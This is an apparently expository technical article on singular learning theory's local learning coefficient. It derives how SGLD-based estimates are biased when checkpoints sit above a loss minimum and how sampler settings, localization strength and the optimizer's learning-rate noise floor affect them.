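# How optimizer state and learning-rate schedule affect estimates of the local learning coefficient

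## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) measures how degenerate a neural network's loss is around a trained solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. Since 2023 researchers have estimated the LLC of image classifiers and language models, often at many points in a single training run, and many interpret its rises and falls as signs that the network's internal structure is changing.

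A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Its loss is a number that increases with its errors on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss at each setting of the weights as a height, over a space with one dimension per weight. A local minimum is a point on this surface with no lower points immediately around it. The landscape is degenerate at a minimum if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged or raise it unusually slowly. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Only the product matters, so if the right answer is 6, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) are equally good, and the minima form a curve instead of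 an isolated point.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way against it. The learning rate η scales each step, and smaller batches give noisier gradients. With momentum, the optimizer steps along a running sum of past gradients; at momentum 0.9, each gradient's contribution shrinks by 10% per step. Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight and uses it to scale that weight's step. These running quantities are the optimizer's state. Most runs raise the learning rate from near zero over the first steps (warmup) and lower it later, smoothly or in sudden drops (decay). The training program periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An LLC estimate uses the weights in a checkpoint but not the optimizer's state or the learning rate at that point in training,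 although both helped determine those weights.

### Volume scaling

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by measuring how much room there is near a minimum. Take a local minimum w* and a ball around it small enough that no point inside has lower loss. Choose a tolerance t, and let V(t) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is less than t above the loss at w*. As t goes to zero, V(t) shrinks, and in the simplest case it shrinks as a power of t:

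V(t) ∝ t^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In general the formula also has a factor of (−log t)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the local multiplicity. In the simplest case m = 1, so this factor equals 1. In terms of information, each time the tolerance halves, it takes λ more bits to pin the weights down to the smaller low-loss region.

Two loss functions of two weights illustrate the exponent λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below t fill a disc of area πt, so the area is proportional to t and λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero along both axes, and the low-loss area inside the square where each weight lies between −1 and 1 is 8t^(1/4) − 4t^(1/2). The first term dominates for small t, so λ = 1/4. A lower LLC means a much larger low-loss region near the minimum. At t = 0.0001, the low-loss area is about 0.0003 for the first loss and 0.76 for the second, in a square whose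 total area is 4.

The LLC can differ along one connected valley of equal loss. In that second landscape, λ is 1/4 at the origin but 1/2 at other points on the line w₁ = 0, where moving w₂ leaves the loss unchanged and moving w₁ increases it quadratically.

If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ is d/2, so each direction contributes 1/2. A direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a direction in which the loss doesn't change contributes zero. This is why people describe the LLC as an effective number of parameters.

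Curvature (h), the second derivative of the loss along one direction, does not affect λ. For the loss a·w₁² + b·w₂², the low-loss area is πt/√(ab). Raising a and b from 1 to 100 makes the valley much steeper and the area a hundred times smaller at every tolerance, but the area is still proportional to t, so λ is still 1. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Lau and colleagues prove the stronger result that no smooth and invertible change of coordinates alters λ, even though such a change can make a valley arbitrarily sharp or flat. So if an estimate changes when only the curvature has changed, the change comes from the estimation procedure.

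### Free energy, and why people see stages

The LLC got its importance from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, with more on those that fit the n examples well. The free energy of a neighbourhood is minus the log of the (unnormalized) probability that falls inside it, so the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, says that for large n

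F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n

where L(w*) is the average loss at the minimum. The terms left out grow more slowly than log n.

The formula trades accuracy against degeneracy, and accuracy counts for more as data accumulate. Suppose minimum A has a loss 0.01 higher than minimum B but an LLC lower by 10. A has the lower free energy as long as 0.01·n is less than 10·log n, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, B has the lower free energy, and most of the probability moves from A to B over a fairly narrow range of n. Watanabe's singular learning process is a sequence of such switches to more accurate and less degenerate solutions.

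Extending this to neural network training relies on an analogy. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied small autoencoders and found abrupt transitions between ways of encoding the data under both Bayesian inference and SGD, with matching abrupt changes in the estimated LLC. Hoogland and colleagues applied the idea to transformers. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, marked the plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries, and called the intervals between them developmental stages. Most of these stages coincided with changes identifiable by other means, such as the model learning to predict common word sequences. One advantage of the method is that it doesn't require knowing in advance what the network will learn.

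It is unsettled how far the theory justifies this. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Hoogland and colleagues leave the general connection between Bayesian learning and SGD as an open problem. They also found stages in which the LLC fell, which the example of minima A and B does not predict, since λ rises there. Besides these questions about what a change in λ would mean, whether λ changed at all has to be judged from an estimate.

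### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can measure V(t) directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so λ is estimated by sampling. Suppose a sampler draws weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w)), where β is an inverse temperature. The product nβ is the sampling strength, and larger values concentrate the samples at lower loss. Since V(t) grows as t^λ, the amount of parameter space with loss between t and t + dt above the minimum is proportional to t^(λ−1)·dt. The sampler weights that space by exp(−nβ·t), so the samples' loss above the minimum follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

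For a single quadratic direction with loss hw²/2, the samples have variance 1/(nβh), so their mean loss is 1/(2nβ). The estimator multiplies this by nβ, so the direction contributes 1/2 whatever its curvature h.

The estimator that Lau and colleagues built on this idea, written λ̂, is

λ̂ = nβ × (mean loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

and most of the work lies in getting the samples. The sampler has to stay near the checkpoint, because a different solution elsewhere in the landscape may have a different LLC. The definition uses a ball with a hard edge, which is awkward to sample from, so Lau and colleagues replace it with a soft pull towards w*. The resulting distribution is the localized posterior:

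p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the average loss on the dataset and γ is the localization strength. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, this gives the same coefficient as the ball does. Their experiments support the conjecture, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions on γ to future work.

To draw from the localized posterior they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. A chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats one update:

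w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + noise

The gradient ∇L_m is computed on a random batch of m examples, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in every coordinate, where ε is the sampler step size. Each update moves the weights downhill, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds noise. The step size ε is unrelated to the learning rate η of the training run, although the downhill part of an update resembles an SGD step with learning rate ε·nβ/2. Exact sampling methods need the gradient on the whole dataset at every step, which takes too much compute at modern scale. SGLD needs much less compute because it uses batches, but it loses the formal guarantee that the samples come from the intended distribution.

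The chain begins at the checkpoint, so its first samples have roughly the checkpoint's loss. If the checkpoint is a minimum, the loss then rises as the noise spreads the weights out, and eventually levels off. Including the samples from before that point, called the burn-in, would lower the average, so researchers usually discard them. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of each chain in their main experiments. Hoogland and colleagues, working with a small regression transformer, discard the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps.

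To estimate the coefficient, the program averages the losses of the retained samples, often over several chains. It usually reuses the batch losses already computed for the gradients. It then subtracts the loss at the checkpoint from this average and multiplies the difference by nβ.

The default temperature, β = 1/log n, comes from a result Watanabe published in 2013. At this temperature, the average total loss of the samples agrees with the free energy in its two leading terms, n·L(w*) and λ·log n. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n leaves λ, which is how the formula for λ̂ works. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in either loss in that formula shifts the estimate by about 72.

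Hoogland and colleagues replace the default nβ with m/log m, where m is the SGLD batch size, so nβ is about 22 for a batch of 100. They found that a large n forces ε down to keep the updates stable, until the gradient term overwhelms the noise and the chains need larger batches and many more steps. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same estimator for transformers but samples with a preconditioned SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight.

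The checkpoint supplies the weights w*. The chain starts at w* and is pulled toward it, and the formula subtracts the loss at w*. The user chooses every other setting, and these choices can differ widely, as they do between Lau and colleagues' largest test networks and Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model.

| Setting | Deep linear networks, about 100M parameters | Language model, about 3M parameters |
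|---|---|---|
| Sampling strength nβ | about 72,000 | about 22 |
| Localization strength γ | 1 | 100 (200 in the paper's own table) |
| Sampler step size ε | 0.00000002 | 0.001 |
| SGLD batch size | 500 | 100 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 200 |

λ̂ depends to some degree on all of these settings, although the true λ depends on none of them. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) accept this and require only that λ̂ rank models correctly, so that a model with a higher λ also gets a higher λ̂, rather than that it be unbiased. Lau and colleagues similarly compare estimates for image classifiers only between networks with the same architecture, data and sampler settings. Fixed settings make a comparison fair only if they work equally well for every model compared, and a step size or chain length that suits one checkpoint can fail at another.

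### Checks against known values

An estimator like this needs testing on models whose exact coefficient is known, and there are few such models. Mathematicians have worked out exact coefficients for certain families, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that handles any polynomial in two variables. No comparable results exist for deep networks with nonlinear layers.

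The most realistic test bed is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It is the a-times-b model from the start of this section with matrices in place of numbers. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate, and in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) used this formula to test the estimator. Until then, the evidence that the estimator found the true value came only from toy models with two parameters. Lau and colleagues included the new test in the AISTATS 2025 version of their paper.

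The test used networks with about a thousand to a hundred million parameters. The experimenters drew the number of layers, the widths and the weights at random, and with probability one half they reduced the rank of a matrix, which makes the network more degenerate. They then fed in random inputs and used the network's outputs as the training labels. The generating weights fit these labels perfectly, so they are at a global minimum. The experimenters ran around a hundred networks for most sizes and 54 for the largest, tuning the sampler once per size. The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values over the whole range, though some chains diverged and yielded no estimate.

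In practice the generating weights are unknown, so a second version of the test ran the estimator on trained weights. SGD trained each network for 50,000 steps with learning rate 0.01 and momentum 0.9, and the estimates remained accurate. This is the strongest published evidence that the method works on trained weights, but the conditions were favorable. The labels contain essentially no noise, so the network can fit every example exactly. At a perfect fit the gradient on each batch is zero, so batch noise doesn't move SGD away from the minimum even at a constant learning rate. After 50,000 steps the weights should therefore be at or very near a minimum. These conditions don't hold for a language model in the middle of training.

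Furman and Lau add two checks on the sampler. First, they compared SGLD with a slower method that uses full gradients and corrects its numerical errors, in a small ReLU network with two hidden layers and on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates, again at the weights that had generated the data. Second, Furman and Lau multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and divided its neighbour by the same constant, which changes the curvature drastically without changing the function. Over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, λ̂ stayed the same to within statistical error. To get that result, they had to adjust the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the rescaling factor they had chosen, which is not known for real networks.

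The experimenters acknowledge several limits. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among all the global minima, while the estimate is for one minimum picked at random. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small but do not know that it is. Success on deep linear networks also does not establish accuracy on nonlinear ones, and Furman and Lau think this cannot be established until there are true theoretical values to compare against. There is also no general proof that SGLD chains converge in this setting.

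### Checkpoints that are not minima

All of these tests were run at or near a minimum, as the theory requires. λ is defined only at a local minimum w*. The estimator also needs one, because the gamma distribution above describes loss measured from the lowest point in the neighbourhood, and the formula subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, assuming it equals the lowest loss nearby. If the checkpoint is above the valley floor (the nearest local minimum or connected set of minima), the formula subtracts too much, and λ̂ can be too low or even negative.

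Most checkpoints sit above the minimum. Early in a run the loss is still falling, and later the noise in the batch gradients can keep the weights above the minimum for as long as the learning rate stays high. The formula still gives a value at these checkpoints, and researchers have mostly used it. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) states that λ is valid in theory only for models that have converged to a minimum, but it tracks λ̂ throughout training because the results looked meaningful. Hoogland and colleagues give a fuller defence, citing the estimator's accuracy on trained deep linear networks, the results of Chen and colleagues, and the stability of their own estimates throughout training once γ was large enough. Those are reasonable grounds for trying it, but the trained linear networks were almost certainly at a minimum, Chen and colleagues got some negative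 values at points of higher loss, and a stable estimate can still be off by a steady amount.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) takes the strict view that λ̂ measured away from a local minimum is "a finite-scale response rather than an LLC estimate". If this is right, a curve of λ̂ over training reflects both the degeneracy of the solution the network is approaching and how far each checkpoint's loss is above the minimum, so a rise or fall in the curve could come from either.

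## What the estimate becomes above the valley floor

A checkpoint's excess loss, ΔL, is its loss minus the loss at the valley floor. Excess loss lowers λ̂, and in simple landscapes an exact formula gives the size of the reduction. The reduction depends mainly on the sampling strength nβ and on how far the chain moves from the checkpoint towards the floor.

### A chain that reaches the floor

Suppose the localization strength γ is so small that the pull towards the checkpoint hardly matters, and the chain runs long enough that its later samples do not depend on where it started. Suppose also that it stays in the same valley and does not escape to a lower region elsewhere. The samples then have the same average loss, L̄, whether the chain starts at the floor or partway up a wall. At the floor the estimate is nβ·(L̄ − L_floor). At the checkpoint the formula subtracts a loss that is higher by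 ΔL, so

λ̂(checkpoint) = λ̂(floor) − nβ·ΔL

This result holds for a valley of any shape, and the checkpoint's position affects the estimate only through its loss. Moving the checkpoint far along a flat valley floor adds no loss, so the estimate stays the same, but moving it a short way up a steep wall can lower the estimate a lot.

The loss w⁴ is a non-quadratic test case, with λ = 1/4 at w = 0. Samples drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβw⁴) have a mean loss of exactly 1/(4nβ), so the estimate at w = 0 is 1/4 for any nβ. If the checkpoint is at w = c, the estimate is 1/4 − nβc⁴. With nβ = 4,621, the estimate is zero at c ≈ 0.086 and about −7.1 at c = 0.2.

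The loss of the samples is on average λ/(nβ) above the floor. If the checkpoint's loss is above the floor but below that average, λ̂ is positive but too small. If it is above the average, λ̂ is negative. So a positive estimate doesn't imply that the checkpoint is at a minimum.

The default temperature gives nβ ≈ 4,621 for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. At that value, an excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46. For a classifier or a language model, this excess means that the model gives the correct answer about 1% less probability on (geometric) average, which few people would notice on a training curve. At nβ ≈ 22, the value Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, the same excess loss lowers the estimate by only about 0.2.

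### What a smaller sampling strength costs

Lowering nβ reduces the effect of excess loss, but it also makes the sampler less sensitive to fine structure at the valley floor. The samples spread over a range of losses of order 1/(nβ), so any feature of the landscape much smaller than that has little effect on their average.

For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, so λ is 1/2. Further out the quartic term dominates, and the valley looks like one with λ = 1/4. With the checkpoint exactly at the floor and no localization, the estimate is about 0.26 at nβ = 22, 0.34 at 4,621 and 0.44 at 72,000. A small excess loss barely affects the estimate at low nβ, but that estimate is close to the quartic term's 1/4 instead of the true 1/2. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, similarly describe the inverse temperature as a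 dial that sets the resolution at which the sampler examines the landscape.

For a checkpoint with a fixed excess loss, more data makes the estimate worse, because the amount the formula wrongly subtracts grows in proportion to nβ = n/log n. Increasing n from 50,000 to 500,000 examples raises nβ from about 4,600 to about 38,000, so an excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 381 instead of 46. When the checkpoint is at a minimum, the estimator's average error at the default temperature vanishes as n grows, as Furman and Lau note.

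### Which loss the floor belongs to

The excess loss in the identity is measured with the sampler's loss, which is not always the training loss. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on large weights but sampled without it. A minimum of the penalized loss is generally not a minimum of the unpenalized one, so these checkpoints would have some excess loss even if SGD had converged completely.

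A single weight shows the size of this effect. Suppose the original loss is (w − 1)²/2 and the penalty is 0.01w². Training settles at w ≈ 0.98, where the original loss is 0.0002 above its minimum. Multiplied by nβ = 4,621, that excess comes to 0.89, which lowers this weight's contribution to the estimate from 0.5 to about −0.39. Lau and colleagues found that stronger penalties went with lower estimates and interpreted this as a sign of simpler solutions. Displacement from the minimum also lowers the estimate, so that experiment alone cannot separate the two effects.

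*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defends a related practice, estimating λ for every agent under one fixed version of the loss. The loss is regret, the reward an agent gives up compared with the best possible behavior, and its exact form depends on some training hyperparameters. The paper argues that this works because all the versions have the same global minima. It also says that interpreting the estimator as an approximation to the true LLC makes sense near a local minimum. The argument holds for agents at the floor, but different versions of the loss can place the same checkpoint at different heights above it.

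### Adding the pull towards the checkpoint

So far the pull towards the checkpoint has been negligible. In a quadratic valley one can include it exactly. Consider one direction with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature and the floor is at w = 0. Put the checkpoint at w = δ and write a = nβh. The localized posterior along this direction is then

p(w) ∝ exp(−aw²/2 − γ(w − δ)²/2)

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(a + γ) and mean γδ/(a + γ). Let r = a/(a + γ). The mean is then (1 − r)δ, so r is the fraction of the distance to the floor that the chain covers on average. As localization gets stronger, r falls from near 1, where the chain settles around the floor, toward 0, where it stays near the checkpoint.

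The mean of w² is the squared mean plus the variance, so nβ times the mean loss of the samples is

(a/2)·(1 − r)²δ² + r/2

and nβ times the loss at the checkpoint is aδ²/2. Subtracting gives this direction's contribution to λ̂:

r/2 − (aδ²/2)·r(2 − r)

The contributions add up over the axes of the quadratic. A checkpoint at the floor would give only the r/2 term. In the displacement term, aδ²/2 is nβ times the excess loss along the given axis, and r(2 − r) is the fraction of it removed when the chain's average position moves downhill. That fraction is between 0 and 1, so the displacement term is never positive. As γ goes to zero, r goes to 1 and the formula reduces to the identity above.

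Factoring out r/2 shows when the contribution turns negative:

(r/2)·[1 − aδ²(2 − r)]

A direction's contribution to the estimate is negative when aδ² is more than 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 1 for weak γ and 1/2 for strong γ. An excess loss of 1/(2nβ) in that direction cancels its contribution when γ is weak, and 1/(4nβ) cancels it when γ is strong. At nβ = 4,621, these losses are about 0.0001 and 0.00005.

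| Displacement aδ² | Weak γ (r ≈ 1) | γ = a (r = 0.5) | γ = 9a (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the floor) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

A large enough γ brings a negative contribution close to zero but does not make it positive. When aδ² is between 1/2 and 1, a large enough γ turns a positive contribution negative. This happens because γ reduces the floor term and the displacement term by different factors. When γ is large, both terms shrink in proportion to r, but the displacement term is twice as large relative to the floor term as it is when γ is small.

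The sum over many directions can behave differently, because γ suppresses shallow directions much more than steep ones. Suppose a model has 100 steep directions (a = 1,000), in which the checkpoint is at the bottom, and 100 shallow ones (a = 10), each displaced so that aδ² = 2. All 200 directions are quadratic, so λ is 100. At γ = 1 the estimate is about −4. At γ = 100 it is about 33, which looks plausible but is 67 below λ. A checkpoint at the floor would give about 50 with the same settings, so γ alone accounts for about 50 of the shortfall and displacement for the other 17. Raising γ until the negative values disappear may therefore produce a smooth positive curve that displacement still affects.

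The curvature at which r equals 1/2 is γ/(nβ). Directions much steeper than this follow the identity almost exactly, while the chain barely moves along much shallower ones. This curvature varies widely across published settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used a small nβ of 30 with a γ of 0.01, whereas Hoogland and colleagues used a small nβ with a γ of 100.

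| Experiment | nβ | γ | Curvature where r = 1/2 | Largest reduction in λ̂ from ΔL = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, largest deep linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 720 |
| Lau and colleagues, image classifiers | 4,621 | 1 | 0.0002 | 46 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 22 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

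The last column gives the full reduction for a chain that reaches the floor. In a direction with curvature 1, the language-model settings give r ≈ 0.18, and the chain recovers about a third of the excess loss. The same settings reduce that direction's contribution at the floor from 0.5 to 0.09, so the distortion relative to the floor value is larger than under a weak pull.

### Chains that stop early

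Real chains may also be too short to reach their long-run distribution. The very first step of SGLD has a simple formula that holds in any smooth landscape. The localization term is zero at this point because the chain starts at the checkpoint, so only the gradient and the noise move the weights. The downhill move lowers the loss by (ε/2)·nβ·‖∇L‖², to first order in ε. The noise raises it by (ε/2)·tr H, where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. The expected change in loss is therefore

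(ε/2)·(tr H − nβ·‖∇L‖²)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the sampler's noise raises the loss. At a checkpoint displaced from the minimum, the gradient steps also lower it. If nβ times the squared gradient is larger than the total curvature (the trace of the Hessian), the loss falls from the first step and the estimate starts out negative.

For a quadratic direction without localization, the formula extends to any number of steps T, as long as the steps are small. Averaged over the noise, the estimate from the samples at step T is

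(1/2)·(1 − aδ²)·(1 − exp(−εaT))

The factor on the right grows from 0 to 1 as the chain settles, and it multiplies both the floor term and the displacement term. A shorter chain or a smaller step size therefore brings the contribution closer to zero without changing its sign. Lau and colleagues ran chains of up to 3,000 steps on their image classifiers, with a step size of 0.0000002. By the last step, a direction of curvature 1 has reached 94% of its long-run contribution, while a direction of curvature 0.01 has reached about 3%. So the chain length, like γ, determines which part of the excess loss counts. Excess loss in very shallow directions would hardly affect these estimates.

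### Saddles and negative curvature

A checkpoint can be at a saddle instead of in a valley. The gradient there is zero, but the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. λ is undefined at a saddle because every ball around it contains points of lower loss, but the estimator still returns a number.

The quadratic formula still holds when h is negative, provided that γ is larger than nβ·|h|. The pull back to the checkpoint is then stronger than the push downhill, so the samples keep a finite spread. But a is now negative, which makes r negative. The r/2 term therefore lowers the estimate even without displacement, because the noise moves the chain downhill on either side. Any displacement along such a direction lowers the estimate further.

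With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature −2 contributes about −0.38, while one with curvature +2 contributes about 0.15. At curvature −4 the contribution is about −3.3, and it goes to minus infinity as the curvature approaches −4.6. Beyond that, the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak to hold the chain, which moves downhill until the landscape curves up again. The size of this limit is γ/(nβ), as in the table above. For the image classifiers it is 0.0002, so almost any downward curvature would carry those chains away from the checkpoint if they ran for long enough.

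The estimate can therefore be positive at a saddle, because thousands of positive directions outweigh a few mildly negative ones in the sum. With a weak pull and a long chain, the estimate depends instead on where the chain ends up. The identity then applies again, with ΔL equal to the height of the saddle above the floor the chain reaches.

### Negative estimates in the literature

Lau and colleagues warn that estimates can be negative when the checkpoint is not near a local minimum, or when it is at one but the chain moves to an area of lower loss. They suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ. They say the first two risk exploring too little, while too large a γ can dominate the gradient and make the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. For such cases, they generally advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, and reducing the step size while lengthening the chain until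 the loss levels off.

By the calculations above, this advice can fix the estimate when the chain has left a real minimum, since a chain that stays there gives a positive value. It cannot fix the estimate at a displaced checkpoint, where a correctly sampling chain moves downhill. In that case, a longer chain with a weak γ brings the amount subtracted from the estimate closer to the full nβ·ΔL.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* goes further than Lau and colleagues.

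A 2026 paper on networks that learn to satisfy differential equations argues that the estimate must be positive at a local minimum, so a negative value means that the chain visited a significant volume of lower loss and that the checkpoint "is not an actual minima". The first conclusion is sound, but the second holds only if the chain stayed in the neighbourhood, because a chain that starts at a local minimum can also find lower loss by crossing into a deeper valley.

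*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* gives examples of this in small autoencoders with a known list of critical points (points where the gradient is zero). Training passes close to several of them. With the same sampler settings throughout training, the estimates at the most degenerate critical points were negative. The paper attributes this to a step size that let chains drop to a lower-loss configuration, and notes that the estimates still ranked the critical points correctly.

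The identity suggests that the correct ranking could come from differences in starting loss rather than in degeneracy. If several chains start at different critical points and end in the same lower region, their samples have the same average loss. The estimates then differ only by nβ times the difference in starting loss, and the chain with the highest starting loss gets the lowest estimate. In this model, critical points with higher loss are generally also more degenerate, so ranking by loss alone would give nearly the same order. With the 1,000 training examples and the default temperature, nβ is about 145, so a loss difference of 0.05 shifts the estimate by about 7, as much as the theoretical coefficient of one of the main critical points.

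A separate test also supports the ranking. The experimenters chose a step size for each group of critical points and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point itself. The estimates were then 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0 for three points whose theoretical values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5, and none of the 18 estimates was negative. The 5% rule makes sense at a critical point, but at a displaced checkpoint it would reject chains that are working correctly. In a single quadratic direction with aδ² = 1 and weak localization, for example, 68% of the samples have a lower loss than the checkpoint.

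Lau and colleagues manually removed negative estimates and diverged chains from their image-classifier runs. They report that these cases were too rare to change the curves. But the remaining estimates can still be displaced. If the value at the floor is 100 and the excess loss lowers it by 46, the estimate is 54, which looks plausible.

### Why estimates can be stable far from a minimum

Hoogland and colleagues are more optimistic. They find it surprising at first sight that the procedure works at all far from a minimum, because one might expect the chains to explore directions in which the loss decreases. They saw stability under strong localization and call explaining it theoretically "an interesting open problem".

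Part of the account follows from the calculations above. When γ is large compared with nβ times the curvature in every direction, the chain barely leaves the checkpoint, and in any smooth landscape the estimate is approximately

(nβ/(2γ))·(tr H − 2nβ·‖∇L‖²)

The chain does move downhill, as Hoogland and colleagues expected. But the noise also pushes it uphill in every direction that curves upwards, and in a network with millions of weights this can easily outweigh the downhill movement. A small nβ also helps keep the estimate positive. If the total curvature is 1,000, the estimate stays positive for gradient norms up to about 4.8 at nβ = 22, but only up to about 0.33 at nβ = 4,621. Negative curvature also explains why stability should appear only above some value of γ, since γ has to exceed nβ times the steepest downward curvature to hold the chain in place.

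This explains the stability, but not why the result should be close to λ. The strong-γ formula depends on the curvature and the gradient, and λ at a minimum depends on neither. Hoogland and colleagues have evidence that their estimates reflect more than this formula. In their regression transformer, the estimate was still rising after about step 20,000, when the Hessian trace had begun to fall. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be just a rescaled trace, but the evidence is not decisive because the comparison leaves out the gradient term, which can also change during training.

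Repeating the estimate does not help detect displacement, because every repeat starts from the same checkpoint with the same excess loss, so the displacement shifts them all equally. For the regression transformer, the standard deviation between estimates with different random seeds averaged only 4.2 over training.

### A different potential

Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the estimator may effectively give the LLC of a different landscape function, one for which the current weights are a critical point. The localized posterior does not provide such a function. Its sampler descends nβ·L(w) + (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖². At the checkpoint w*, the quadratic term has zero gradient, so the total gradient is nβ·∇L(w*), which vanishes only if the checkpoint was already a critical point of the loss.

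Chen and Murfet propose that the estimate describes an "effective" data distribution that leaves out small patterns in the data. They break down the patterns in sequence data into components they call modes, and argue theoretically that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain size, which depends on the data. A network can be at a minimum for the effective distribution while it is still some way from a minimum for the full one, and they present this as the reason reliable estimates are possible at points that are not strict minima.

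The identity is consistent with their argument when the remaining excess loss is small, since an excess well below λ/(nβ) makes little relative difference to λ̂. Their argument fits a network that has learned the main patterns but not yet the fine ones. It gives less support to estimates at a checkpoint that training noise has pushed up a steep wall, because the excess loss there may come from patterns the network has already learned, which the effective distribution includes.

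Another approach uses a potential that has its minimum at the checkpoint by construction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby weights using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, instead of the loss. If the divergence compares a perturbed network's predictions with the checkpoint's own, it is zero at the checkpoint and nonnegative everywhere else. According to the paper, this makes it possible to study networks far from local minima "without an ad-hoc localizing term".

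In the quadratic example, replacing the loss with h(w − δ)²/2, which is centred on the checkpoint, removes the displacement term, so the direction contributes 1/2 wherever the checkpoint is. However, the estimate then describes how many nearby weights compute nearly the same function as the checkpoint, including any errors it makes, and that can differ from the degeneracy of the solution at the valley floor.

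## How the optimizer and its schedule set the height above the floor

A checkpoint from the middle of training can be above the valley floor for two reasons. The weights may still be descending, or they may have arrived and be jittering around the floor because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, a study of learning-rate schedules for language models, start from a standard bound with a term for each. For SGD at a constant learning rate η on a convex loss,

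excess loss after t steps ≤ (1 − ηh)^t·D² + ησ²

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum, h measures the curvature and σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise. The first term shrinks with every step, and it shrinks faster at a higher learning rate. The second term does not shrink however long training lasts, and it grows with the learning rate. This second term corresponds to the noise floor. Cutting the learning rate lowers the noise floor, and because excess loss reduces λ̂ by up to nβ·ΔL, λ̂ then rises even if the network stays in the same valley.

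### The noise floor of SGD

In a quadratic valley the noise floor has an exact formula. Take one direction with loss hw²/2 and the floor at w = 0. The gradient on the whole dataset is hw. On a batch of B examples it is hw plus a random error with variance c/B, where c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. One SGD step is then

w ← (1 − ηh)·w − η·(error)

The first part pulls the weight towards the floor and the second part pushes it somewhere at random. If w has variance V before the step, it has variance (1 − ηh)²·V + η²c/B afterwards. The two are equal, and the variance stops changing, when

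V = ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh))

The average excess loss in this direction is hV/2, which is ηc/(2B(2 − ηh)), or about ηc/(4B) when ηh is much smaller than 2.

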